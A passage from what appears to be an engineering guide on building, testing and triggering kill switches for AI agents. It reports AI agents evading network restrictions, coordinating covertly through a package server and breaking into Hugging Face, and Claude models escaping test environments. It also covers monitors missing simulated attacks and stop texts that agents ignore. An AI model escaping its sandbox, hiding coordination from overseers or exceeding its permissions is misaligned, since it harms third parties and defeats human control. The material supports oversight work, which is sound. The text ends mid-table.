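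Chromium has a stricter system for exceptions. A flag that never expires needs a written reason and a central team's approval, and an automatic test checks the separate file that lists the permitted flags (Chromium, 2019). The team usually approves a flag only if, for at least six months, developers have regularly asked people to change it. That condition suits the debugging tools it was meant for, but it would rule out most kill switches, which people hope never to use. Exemptions for kill switches therefore have to depend on what the switch is for.

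Before deleting a release flag, the team should check whether there is another quick way to turn the feature off. If not, the team should build and test a separate kill switch, with its own name and owner, before retiring the flag. This matters more for AI features than for ordinary ones because the model can change while the company's own code stays the same, so three months without problems are weaker evidence that the feature no longer needs an off switch.

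### Replacing a control on every machine

When a team replaces a switch, every machine that reads the new one should be ready before anything sends it. To rename a value, Protocol Buffers' maintainers recommend that developers first add the new name while programs continue to send the old one. The senders change to the new name once every receiver understands both, and then the developers delete the old name. By this rule, no order should have carried Knight's flag until all eight servers had the new code.

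Installing a bad change in stages limits the damage only if the early stages run the new code, and at Knight they apparently did not. Knight could have disconnected each server from the market and sent it a few test orders with the flag set. The eighth server would then have started Power Peg, but its orders would not have reached the market.

Changes to settings need to be released in stages, just as new code does. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025. It failed again on 5 December for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications that rely on it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both failures began with a change of settings that went to data centres around the world at once. The company already released new software in stages, first to its own staff and then to a growing share of customers,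 and its system automatically restored the old version if something went wrong. It planned to extend this system to settings by the end of March 2026.

An agent's instructions and tool descriptions are settings in this sense, and changing one sentence in them can alter the agent's behaviour as much as new code would. Changes should go to a few sessions first, except for an emergency stop, which has to reach every machine immediately.

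A second reviewer helps, but the number of machines matters more than people tend to expect. If a technician has a 1% chance of missing each server, the chance of getting all eight right is 0.99 multiplied by itself eight times, or 92.3%. That leaves a 7.7% chance of at least one miss. In general:

```
chance of at least one miss = 1 - (1 - chance of missing each machine)^(number of machines)
```

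| Chance of missing each machine | Number of machines | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% |

The second row could represent Knight with a reviewer who catches nine out of ten missed machines. With 1,000 machines, the same care would fail more often than not. To cut that risk to 1%, the team could miss only one machine in 100,000, which is unrealistic for people working through a list.

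The formula assumes that misses are independent, but mistakes often have a common cause. If the list of servers is out of date, the technician and the reviewer may both work from it and miss the same server. The check should therefore use a different source, such as a record of which machines are receiving work.

Software can do this every time:

```
for each machine and each running session:
    if it does not report, or reports the wrong version:
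        send it no new work
turn on the new flag only when every one reports the expected version
```

A version label can be wrong, so each machine should calculate and report a fingerprint of the code and settings it is running. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if any part of the code or settings changes. A machine that does not report one should count as a failure, since a forgotten server may be too old to have the reporting program.

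This check should include long-running agent sessions because a session that started on Monday may still be using Monday's instructions on Thursday. Each session should report fingerprints of its instructions and tool list before it uses a tool. If they are out of date, the software can let the session finish its current step and then restart it. Most operators cannot fingerprint a model that runs on the provider's machines, but they can record the model name returned with each answer. This would have caught Google's switch from its March model to its May one. If a provider changes a model without changing its name, only regular testing with a set of questions is likely to reveal the change.

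### A rollback is a new release

The previous version of a system worked with the orders, flags and data of its time. Rolling back, as Knight did, runs that old code on current inputs, perhaps for the first time, so a rollback needs testing like any other release.

Before each release, the team should run the previous version with the inputs and flags that the new release will bring, so that they don't have to start testing during an emergency. At Knight, sending one order with the flag to a disconnected server that still had the old code would have shown that rolling back was dangerous. The team would then have known to remove the flag from incoming orders first, or not to roll back at all.

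Cloudflare's automatic rollbacks are consistent with this, even though no person is involved, because most machines are still running the old version on current traffic during a staged release and the team can see whether they are handling it. Knight could have made a similar comparison on 1 August, when a simple count of outgoing orders from each server would have pointed to the old code as the problem.

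Rolling back too far can also undo a retirement. If a team deleted an old function in March, the February version still contains both the function and the check that starts it. There is some protection if nobody has reused the flag's name, because nothing should be sending the old flag. The team should still record the oldest version that is safe to restore.

Even a quick and correct rollback may not end the trouble. On 12 May 2020, the workplace messaging service Slack turned on a flag for some users and exposed an old performance fault. *Feature Flag Anti-Patterns*, a blog post by the flag software company Featureflip, reports that Slack reversed the change within minutes. By then the extra load had set off a series of other problems, and users lost service late that afternoon.

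For an agent, an "earlier version" has several parts, and restoring only one of them can create a combination that nobody has tried:

| Part | What may have changed since | Before going back |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider may have withdrawn it or pointed its name at another model | Confirm which model answers, and repeat the safety tests |
| Instructions | The old text may mention retired tools or allow things the company has since forbidden | Compare it with the list of retired names and the current rules |
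| Saved notes | The newer version has written notes that the older one will read | Test with a copy of the current notes |
| Credentials | The old settings may contain cancelled tokens | Issue new ones and leave the old ones cancelled |
| Running sessions | Some still use the newer version | Stop them or let them finish |

If the shop in the earlier example has since deleted the old sentence about approving small refunds, restoring last year's instructions to fix an unrelated fault would give that permission back to an agent that now has a working refund tool.

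An earlier model may also be less safe than newer ones, as Claude Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's simulated security tests. An operator who returned to Mythos 5 because a newer model was making formatting mistakes could fix a minor problem but create a serious danger. It is usually better to stop the agent first, which the operator can do without knowing the cause of the problem, and then test the earlier version while the agent is off. If no earlier version passes, the agent should stay off until a repaired one does.

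## Building a kill switch and testing that it works

Stopping a faulty agent before repairing it helps only if the stop works. A kill switch can easily fail if it is also used for something else. Suppose a company's nightly backup program turns on a switch named "agent off" at midnight and turns it off again at one. If an operator uses the switch at half past twelve because the agent is leaking files, the backup program will restart the agent at one. A kill switch therefore needs its own name, stored value and code, and no other program should be able to release it.

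Vendors use the term "kill switch" loosely. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that detects when an agent's trigger keeps firing on the same records and stops it, so that customers don't pay for repeated work. This usefully limits waste, but an operator might expect a feature with that name to stop an agent that was deleting files.

A stop command can also depend on a feature flag. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents a command that ends one session of an agent on its cloud. The request can include a line that opts in to preview features, and Microsoft requires that line for operations it has not fully released. An emergency script saved with that line might fail after the preview ends, so the team should test the script again whenever Microsoft changes the service.

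### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

A kill switch has to work even when the agent and the system around it have failed. If the agent's own program has to check the switch, the switch may not work when that program freezes partway through a task. If the agent has administrator rights over the account where the switch is stored, it can change the switch, perhaps while tidying up settings that look unused. The operator should keep the switch in a separate account, give the agent no credentials for it, and have a different program enforce it.

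Staff also need a way to reach the switch during an accident, when the company's usual sign-in page may be down. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said the effectiveness of one commercial kill switch depends partly on whether the agent or the security system itself has been compromised (quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?*, 2026).

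People seldom use a kill switch's separate account, so they may not notice when its password expires or the only person who knew it leaves. A more independent switch therefore depends more on deliberate tests.

### How much to stop, and where

MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce that makes software for connecting business systems, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent, or everything in a customer's account. MuleSoft justifies the narrower stops by arguing that operators hesitate to use an emergency control when the evidence is unclear, especially if it would also take a dozen healthy agents offline.

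A stop that is too narrow can miss the problem. Ending one session does not help if the fault is in instructions that every session shares, or if the session has already started sub-agents. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. That works when the operator knows where the fault is. Otherwise, if the agent's actions are irreversible, it makes more sense to stop more agents than may be necessary and then restart the healthy ones one at a time.

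The operator also has to choose the layer at which to act. Feldgoise and colleagues describe several, from hardware to software, and point out that each has one or more owners with the technical power to stop something there. The owner is often not the company that built the AI system. The table applies this idea to an agent:

| Layer | How to stop the agent | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
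|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Send text telling the model to stop | The operator, or anyone whose text the model reads | Everything, if the model ignores the text |
| Tool access | Refuse every tool call | The operator | Sub-agents and scripts that bypass the check |
| Credentials | Cancel the agent's tokens and passwords | The operator's security team or an outside service | Work that needs no credentials, or uses ones the agent found elsewhere |
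| Model inference (running the model to get its next answer) | Refuse the agent's requests to the model | The model's provider, or whoever runs the relay to it | Scripts and scheduled jobs that need no model |
| Network | Block the machine's connections | The network team or internet provider | Work on the machine itself |
| Hardware | Cut the power | The owner of the machine or data centre | Copies and jobs on other machines |

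The lower layers are harder for an agent to get around, but using them requires more coordination and usually stops more unrelated work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped its enclosure without its operator's knowledge might require a combination of broad stops, and therefore the involvement of several owners. An operator should list those owners and their emergency contacts in advance.

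Even a single layer may need more than one action. To stop an agent from getting new tokens in Okta's sign-in management system, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. A token the agent already holds may still work until it expires, depending on how the outside service checks it. An operator should find out how long tokens last, because the stop could take that long.

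For most agents, a sensible combination is to block tool calls, which takes effect quickly, and to cancel credentials as a backstop.

### Two commercial switches

MuleSoft's kill switch works mainly by blocking an agent's access to AI models. Agents send requests to these models through relays called model proxies, and the switch makes the proxies refuse that agent's requests. When MuleSoft first announced the product, it said the switch would also revoke the agent's tokens and that the stop would hold "even if the agent tries to evade it".

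According to the setup instructions in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and customers have to install it separately on each proxy. If a team later adds a proxy and forgets to install the switch on it, a stopped agent that can use that proxy will still be able to reach a model. Knight's technician made the same kind of mistake by not copying the new code to the eighth server.

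An operator can also block agents by typing in their names, but each name must match the agent's identity exactly. A typo would presumably leave the agent the operator meant to block running.

MuleSoft also advertises a "Restore" command that returns an agent to its exact state before the stop. This is convenient after a false alarm. But if a hostile message in the agent's conversation caused the trouble, the restored state presumably includes that message.

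The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. Its product page, CrowdStrike (2026), describes a switch that ends malicious agents on the devices where they run and stops them from restarting, but a notice at the bottom warns that the page may describe unreleased features. On launch day, customers could only block an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development*. The company had given no date for the feature that would end agents on devices. In the summary of its announcement, CrowdStrike described the switch as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

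A customer who read only the main text of that page could have bought a stale switch. An agent that loses its model cannot choose a new action, but a script it already started may keep deleting files. These descriptions also come from vendors writing about their own products. Analysts cited by Slashdot said that only extensive use in live systems would show how well CrowdStrike's switch works.

### The kill switch that took down websites

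The second of Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025 began on 5 December, when its engineers used a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

That week the industry had learned of a serious security hole in React Server Components, software that many websites use. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory and checks it for attacks. To protect more customers, engineers were raising the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While releasing this change in stages, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool just then, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.

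Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch built to disable misbehaving firewall rules quickly. It had worked several times before, and they followed the written procedure for it. Each rule has a filter that selects traffic and an action to take, such as "block" or "log". The test tool relied on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of that type.

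The switch made the program skip the rule, as intended. But a later step in the program still expected the rule to have produced results. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
if the kill switch is on for this rule:
    skip the rule
...
if the rule's action is "execute":
    fetch the results of the rules it ran
```

Because the program had skipped the rule, there were no results to fetch. The program failed, and visitors got an error message instead of the website. This bug had been in the code for many years.

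The change went out at 8:47 a.m. UTC through a system that updates all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and it reached the whole network by 8:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 8:50. They reversed the change at 9:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The failure affected only customers who ran an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its standard set of firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. Cloudflare's newer software was unaffected because it is written in a programming language that prevents this type of error.

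Unlike Knight's flag, this was a real kill switch, and nobody had retired it or changed its meaning. All its past successes were with other types of rule, so they gave no evidence about this type. Its failure also differed from that of a switch that does nothing, because it stopped what the engineers wanted to stop and a great deal more.

Using an emergency control for a routine change made the damage worse. An emergency stop has to skip the gradual release that might catch a mistake, but turning off an unneeded test tool was not urgent, so Cloudflare could have done it on a few machines first. The bug was already there before anybody used the switch that morning, though. If the engineers had waited for a real emergency involving an "execute" rule, they would have discovered the bug while dealing with another problem. A trial on one isolated machine with the older software and the standard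 rules could have exposed it without affecting customers.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, strongly supports kill switches but warns that every feature meant to make a system more reliable also adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail. This is a good reason to keep a kill switch simple. It is also a reason to test it on every kind of thing it may have to stop. For an agent, that includes:

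- a tool call that takes an hour to finish
- a message waiting in a queue
- a job the agent has scheduled for next week
- a sub-agent, and any agents that the sub-agent has started
- a script on another machine that no longer needs the model
- a session that is waiting for a person's approval
- an agent that the system restarts automatically whenever it ends

Many systems restart a program that has crashed, and they may not distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. A test should therefore continue for several minutes after the agent appears to have stopped, to check that it stays off.

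### How often to test

Engineers who look after emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants have a simple way to decide how often to test them. A shutdown valve may spend years open and then have to close once. If it has rusted in place, nobody will know until somebody tries to close it. A proof test is a deliberate trial to find such hidden failures, and the chance that the valve will not work when needed is roughly:

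```
average chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2
```

The division by two is there because a failure can happen at any time between two tests. A failure just after a test stays hidden for almost the whole interval, while one just before the next test is found quickly, so the average is half the interval.

Suppose a kill switch develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years:

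| Time between tests | Average chance that the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.1% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One year | 5% |

These are averages. With yearly tests, the chance rises from close to zero just after a test to nearly 10% just before the next. The formula also assumes quick repairs and becomes inaccurate when failures are likely within a single test interval.

A second, independent switch helps a great deal. If a company tests both switches once a year, the chance that neither works is about 0.3%. But if both switches read their values from the same service, one outage can disable both, so the second adds much less protection than an independent switch would.

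The formula also assumes that a test would find every failure. Suppose monthly tests can find only 90% of possible failures, because they never cover one kind of tool, and the other 10% stay hidden for the five years that the system is in use. The average chance of failure over those years is then:

```
failures the tests can find:       0.09 × 1/12 ÷ 2  ≈  0.4%
failures the tests cannot find:    0.01 × 5 ÷ 2     =  2.5%
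total                                               ≈  2.9%
```

The tenth that the tests miss accounts for most of the risk. Testing weekly instead of monthly would reduce the total only to about 2.6%, whereas adding the untested tool to the tests would reduce it to 0.4%. Cloudflare could have tested its kill switch on "block" rules every day for years without finding the bug in "execute" rules.

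A valve rusts a little every day, so it may fail at almost any time. Software does not wear out, so a kill switch that worked yesterday will normally work today unless something has changed, such as the agent's model, tools or permissions, or the machine it runs on. If a team tests the switch on the first of each month and installs a new tool on the second, the switch may be broken for four weeks before the next test.

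The team may also be most likely to need the switch during those four weeks, because a new tool can introduce new faults in the agent as well as break the switch. The formula treats faults in the agent and faults in the switch as unrelated, so it can understate the risk. Knight's failure came on the first morning it used its new software.

The team should therefore test the switch after every change to the model, tools, permissions or instructions, before the changed agent starts live work. This test can be automated. Regular tests are still worthwhile because some changes happen without the team doing anything. For example, passwords expire, and a provider may point a model's name at a different model. The formula is a reasonable guide to how often to run these regular tests, though nobody has good figures for how often agents' kill switches fail.

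### Stop signals that the model has to read

Tests of a text stop signal are harder to interpret, because the model may obey the signal in one run and ignore it in the next. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) measures how often such text works. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or looking for security holes in a shop's website. The requests use ten known methods of getting round a model's safety training. The researchers put a stop text in the second page the agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped at once, before doing anything harmful.

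They tried four kinds of text. The first three were a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing real computer-misuse laws, and a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude for itself that its task was illegitimate.

The main results exclude runs in which the model refused the job before reaching the second page. Averaged over all four texts, GPT-5.2 stopped most often, in 46.2% of the remaining runs, compared with 25.7% for Qwen3.6 and 8.9% for Gemma4. These averages include the optimised string, which hardly ever worked. The best single result was 98%, for AutoGuard with a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images.

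The differences between models matter most when an operator replaces one with another. In the standard setup, the legal notice stopped GPT-5.2 in 73% of runs but Gemma4 in only 3%. If a company changed from GPT-5.2 to Gemma4 to save money, the same stop text would have almost no effect. An operator who relies on this kind of text has to test it again with every new model.

The text can also be less effective when the agent's other instructions conflict with it. When Lee and colleagues gave Grok-4.3 standing instructions to ignore stop signals on web pages, the share of all runs that AutoGuard stopped fell from 71% to 31%.

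None of the texts separated harmful agents from harmless ones well. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 250 legitimate tasks on pages that contained the same texts:

| Text on the page | Harmful runs stopped at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Direct command | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

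This is a serious problem for a website's owner, who wants to turn away bad agents and keep serving good ones. It matters less to an operator who sends the text only when an agent has to stop. But if text on a web page can stop a model, the operator has to worry that anyone who can write on a page the model reads can stop it too.

The experiment tested only web agents, ran each combination only once, and always gave the agent the text, which a real agent might never load. The agents were also told to do harm, and a model that has made an honest mistake may be more willing to stop. A message from the agent's own operator would presumably carry more weight than text on a stranger's page.

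A text instruction that will only probably stop an agent is a poor emergency control. If the instruction worked in all 300 tests, the operator could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time, and only in situations like the tests. Text is more useful for asking the agent to finish tidily, with ordinary code that blocks its tools and credentials if it hasn't stopped within about a minute.

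### Timing the stop

A switch that works may still be too slow. tianpan.co compares many AI kill switches to a fire extinguisher that somebody has signed for without anyone timing how long it takes to reach. Reviewers confirm that the switch exists, but its speed depends on equipment that nobody has measured.

Time to stop is made up of several delays. Here is an invented example for an agent that checks its switch every five minutes:

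| Delay after the decision to stop | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The operator signs in and finds the right agent | 3 minutes |
| The new value reaches the agent's machine | 1 minute |
| The agent's software next checks the switch | 5 minutes |
| The tool call already in progress finishes | 10 minutes |
| **Total** | **19 minutes** |

Delivering the new value faster would save at most a minute. If the software checked the switch before every tool call and could cancel calls in progress, the total would fall to about four minutes, and most of the remaining delay would come from the operator. Similarly, Cloudflare's change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, but 21 minutes passed between the declaration of the incident and the reversal.

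An operator can measure all this with a harmless test agent that uses each tool once a second while an outside system records the time of every action. During a drill, someone notes the time they decide to stop the agent, then uses the switch. The last entry in the outside record shows when the agent stopped. The switch's screen is not good evidence, because it may show "stopped" as soon as the switch has sent the command.

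The slowest drill matters more than the average. If nine drills take one minute and the tenth takes 12, the average is 2.1 minutes, but a shutdown in a real accident could also take 12. The tenth drill may have been slow because the person on duty did not have permission to use the switch. Some drills should therefore take place at weekends and at night, without the engineer who built the switch.

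MuleSoft recommends stopping and restoring an agent that is not doing live work, "so the first real one is not the first attempt". This is a safe start, but a test system often has fewer machines and different permissions. The operator should therefore eventually stop a live agent too, at a quiet time and with its unfinished work backed up. The drill should also cover restarting, since operators will be slower to stop an agent if they are unsure how to restart it.

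### When nobody can reach the switch

The connection between an agent and its kill switch will sometimes break. If the agent stops when this happens, it fails closed, and if it keeps running, it fails open. Surfing Complexity describes this choice as a trade-off between security and reliability.

After the December outage, Cloudflare said it would make more of its systems fail open. If a settings file is damaged, the software would go back to settings known to work or let traffic through without checking how dangerous it is. Some customers will probably be able to choose whether their systems fail open. Failing open is reasonable for many websites, because letting everybody through the firewall for 20 minutes may do no harm, whereas blocking every visitor definitely will.

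According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed the opposite approach for AI chips in 2024. The chips would need a valid licence to work. An AI system could not escape this control by cutting its connection to the licensing service, because that would stop the system too. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against determined attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. A fault in the licensing service could also stop many chips that were doing useful work.

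Most agents can use something between the two. The operator can give an agent permission to run for five minutes at a time, and the operator's software can renew that permission every minute while the kill switch is reachable and has not been used. If the connection fails, the agent can continue until its current permission runs out, so it can never start a new action more than five minutes after losing contact. If the connection failed ten times a year for two minutes and once a year for an hour, the agent would work through the ten short failures and stop during the long one.

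How long a permission lasts should depend on what the agent could do in that time. An agent that makes payments might need a new permission for each one. An agent could also lose its abilities in stages, so that after losing contact it can still read files but can't send or delete anything.

Stopping an agent is sometimes dangerous. If an agent controls the cooling in a building full of computers, stopping it could let them overheat. It should instead hand control to an ordinary thermostat that works without the agent or the connection. In every case, the program that enforces the time limit has to run outside the agent. The operator should test it by disconnecting the switch and checking that the agent stops or hands over control on time.

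## Detecting a fault and deciding to stop

A kill switch that passes every test is still useless if nobody uses it in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had several warnings that its agents were misbehaving, but the agents kept working and broke into another company's servers. Before an accident happens, an operator should decide which signals count as alarms, which limits stop the agent automatically, who may stop it without asking permission, and when to stop it even if nobody knows the cause yet.

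### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work without internet access, first in training and later in ExploitGym, a security test in which a model attacks software to find a hidden code. Most were also supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They left messages for each other in it and used it to fetch web pages.

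An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, staff traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Staff made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers.

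Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after another internal alarm.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Such warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, as Knight's e-mails were. But the staff who investigated the June alarm had found the cause of the scan. Knowing the cause did not make the scan harmless, though they may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test.

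### Which signals count as alarms

An operator can decide in advance how to respond to each kind of signal, so that the person on duty doesn't have to judge its importance at three in the morning. For an agent that can do lasting harm, a reasonable list might be:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent gets past a restriction, such as a network block | Stop it automatically and call the person on duty |
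| The agent reaches a cap on actions, spending or deletions | Pause it automatically and alert its owner |
| A bank, customer or other outsider reports something odd | Call the person on duty, who pauses the agent unless there is a harmless explanation |
| The monitoring program stops reporting | Pause the agent until monitoring resumes |
| The agent makes an unusual but permitted tool call | Record it for review the next day |

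OpenAI is writing a list of this kind for its own models. The list includes attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

Some signals are visible only to a program that reads everything the agent does, which takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that starts with detectors that need little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. Even so, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

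Monitoring can also miss a lot. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. An agent therefore also needs limits that work even if monitoring doesn't flag its behaviour as suspicious.

### Limits that need no person

The simplest such limit is a cap. Before each tool call, ordinary software outside the model adds up what the agent has done so far:

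```
before each tool call:
    if it would bring today's deletions above 20
    or today's spending above $500
    or this hour's actions above 300:
        block the call, pause the agent and alert its owner
```

An operator can set each cap a little above the agent's total on its busiest normal day. If an agent has never needed to delete more than 12 files in a day, a daily cap of 20 will rarely interrupt useful work, and it limits a fault to 20 deletions a day. The count has to include the agent's sub-agents, because ten of them with a cap of 20 each could delete 200 files. The cap also has to be able to block the action, which Knight's $2 million limit could not do.

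Hourly and daily caps catch different faults. An agent that repeats a payment every second will reach the hourly cap on actions within five minutes. One that makes a wrong payment every ten minutes may never reach the hourly cap but will eventually reach the daily cap on spending.

Caps do not catch a single bad action. An agent that e-mails the whole customer list to a stranger has sent only one message. To catch that, software has to compare the agent's actions with the job somebody gave it. Suppose the job is to refund order 1182, which cost $40:

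| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 1182 | Allow |
| Refund $40 on order 1182 again | Block, because the total would be $80 |
| Refund $40 on order 1183 | Block, because it is the wrong order |
| Change the customer's address | Block, because the job does not include it |

Ordinary code can make this comparison when the job is specific. If the job is to "tidy up this project", nobody can list every permitted action in advance, so a second model may have to judge whether an action is permitted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. The monitor should alert a person and end the exercise if a run goes outside that scope.

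OpenAI runs a similar check for developers who build agents on its models. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the response to a warning depends on how the developer's program sends its requests. With some methods, the system can block the rest of the conversation. With others it can only send an alert, and the check does not cover one widely used method. A developer who has set up alerts could easily assume that automatic stopping is also on, which would make it a stale switch. The check also runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the system flags it.

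### When to stop before the cause is known

When an alarm sounds, the operator usually doesn't know whether the fault is real. Letting the agent run during the diagnosis risks more harm, but stopping it also costs something. A reasonable rule is to stop when:

```
probability of a real fault × harm expected while diagnosing > cost of stopping
```

The harm here is the damage a real fault would do during the diagnosis. An operator can estimate it by using the earlier formula for lasting harm, replacing the time to stop with the length of the diagnosis, and adding the cost of repairing any reversible damage. Dividing the cost of stopping by this harm gives the threshold, which is the lowest probability of a real fault at which stopping is worthwhile.

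In two invented examples, diagnosing the fault takes 30 minutes. In the first, an engineer paid $100 an hour could undo all of a coding agent's mistakes in four hours. In the second, an e-mail agent sends ten confidential messages a minute, and each one that reaches the wrong person does $100 of permanent harm.

| | Coding agent | E-mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during diagnosis if the fault is real | $400 | $30,000 |
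| Cost of stopping | $100 | $100 |
| **Threshold for stopping** | **25%** | **0.33%, or 1 in 300** |

Most alarms will be false even with a good monitor, because real faults are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 80% of the faulty runs but also flags 0.1% of the others. In a million runs, it will raise 80 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so any one alarm has about a 7% chance of being real. A big company can have many more runs than that. AiNews reported that an OpenAI monitor reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents.

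With a 7% chance of a real fault, the expected harm from letting the coding agent continue is $28. That is less than the $100 cost of stopping it, so somebody should investigate while the agent keeps working. For the e-mail agent, the expected harm is $2,100, so the operator should stop it at once, even though the alarm is probably false.

Having no idea of the cause is a further reason to stop, because diagnosis will probably take longer. Suppose the $100 cost of stopping the coding agent is made up of a fixed $70 for the restart and $30 for lost work, at $1 a minute. If diagnosis takes two hours, stopping costs $190, but the harm from leaving a real fault running rises to $1,600. The threshold for stopping therefore falls from 25% to 12%. Knight's engineers didn't know how long their search would take, which was a good reason to disconnect SMARS before they began.

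The threshold also falls as an agent gets more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) notes that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its models enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. An operator should recalculate the threshold whenever the agent gets a new tool.

All these figures are guesses, but the two agents differ so much that rough figures are enough. Even if the e-mail agent's estimated harm were ten times too high, its threshold would be only about 3%. Nobody should be working out these figures during an emergency, so the operator can do the sums beforehand and turn them into a short instruction, such as "stop the e-mail agent after any serious alarm".

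### Who may stop the agent

A low threshold does not help much if the engineer on duty has to wake a manager before acting. If the e-mail agent's fault is real, it would do $20,000 of harm during a 20-minute wait for approval. The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking, and should know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. Restarting it can require a second person's approval, because keeping an agent off for another 20 minutes usually costs much less than letting it misbehave for that long.

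The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the alarm. An agent that can do permanent harm should stop.

### What the laboratories do

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause a model's activity after a critical alarm unless they can establish that the alarm is false. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system calls the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. In June, before this change, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

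If both steps take the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. Stopping within an hour would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which developed over several days. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But the e-mail agent above could send 600 messages in an hour and do $60,000 of harm.

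OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff it calls do not respond quickly. Its stated "end goal" is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that the company had told two members of Congress about this work. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) still listed a human response after four automatic layers of monitoring.

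In July, OpenAI also had more to shut down after it first decided to stop. It ended the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm on 19 July, but did not report until 23 July that everything using that family of models was off. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version. The company is now building tools that can find and halt tests across all its systems by the type of agent or task.

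In its own security tests, Anthropic stops an agent first and investigates afterwards. After the break-ins by its Claude models, it built a program that detects attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping first makes sense in a test, because a false alarm interrupts only one run. Anthropic built a similar program for its riskier training environments, but it checks most other internal work by its agents only afterwards.

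Google does not seem to have published a comparable procedure for AI agents, but it has published the times for each stage of an emergency stop in its cloud business.

### Forty minutes at Google Cloud

On 29 May 2025 Google added new code to Service Control, a program that checks customers' requests against their quotas and other policies. The code came with a "red button" that could turn it off. According to Google's report, which its cloud customer Ventrata reposted, the company released the code one region at a time. This did not reveal the fault, because the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change. In June somebody made such a change. It spread around the world almost instantly, and Service Control began to crash.

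Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, quotes the times that Google gave for its response. They divide the stop roughly as follows:

| Stage | Minutes from the start | Length |
|---|---|---|
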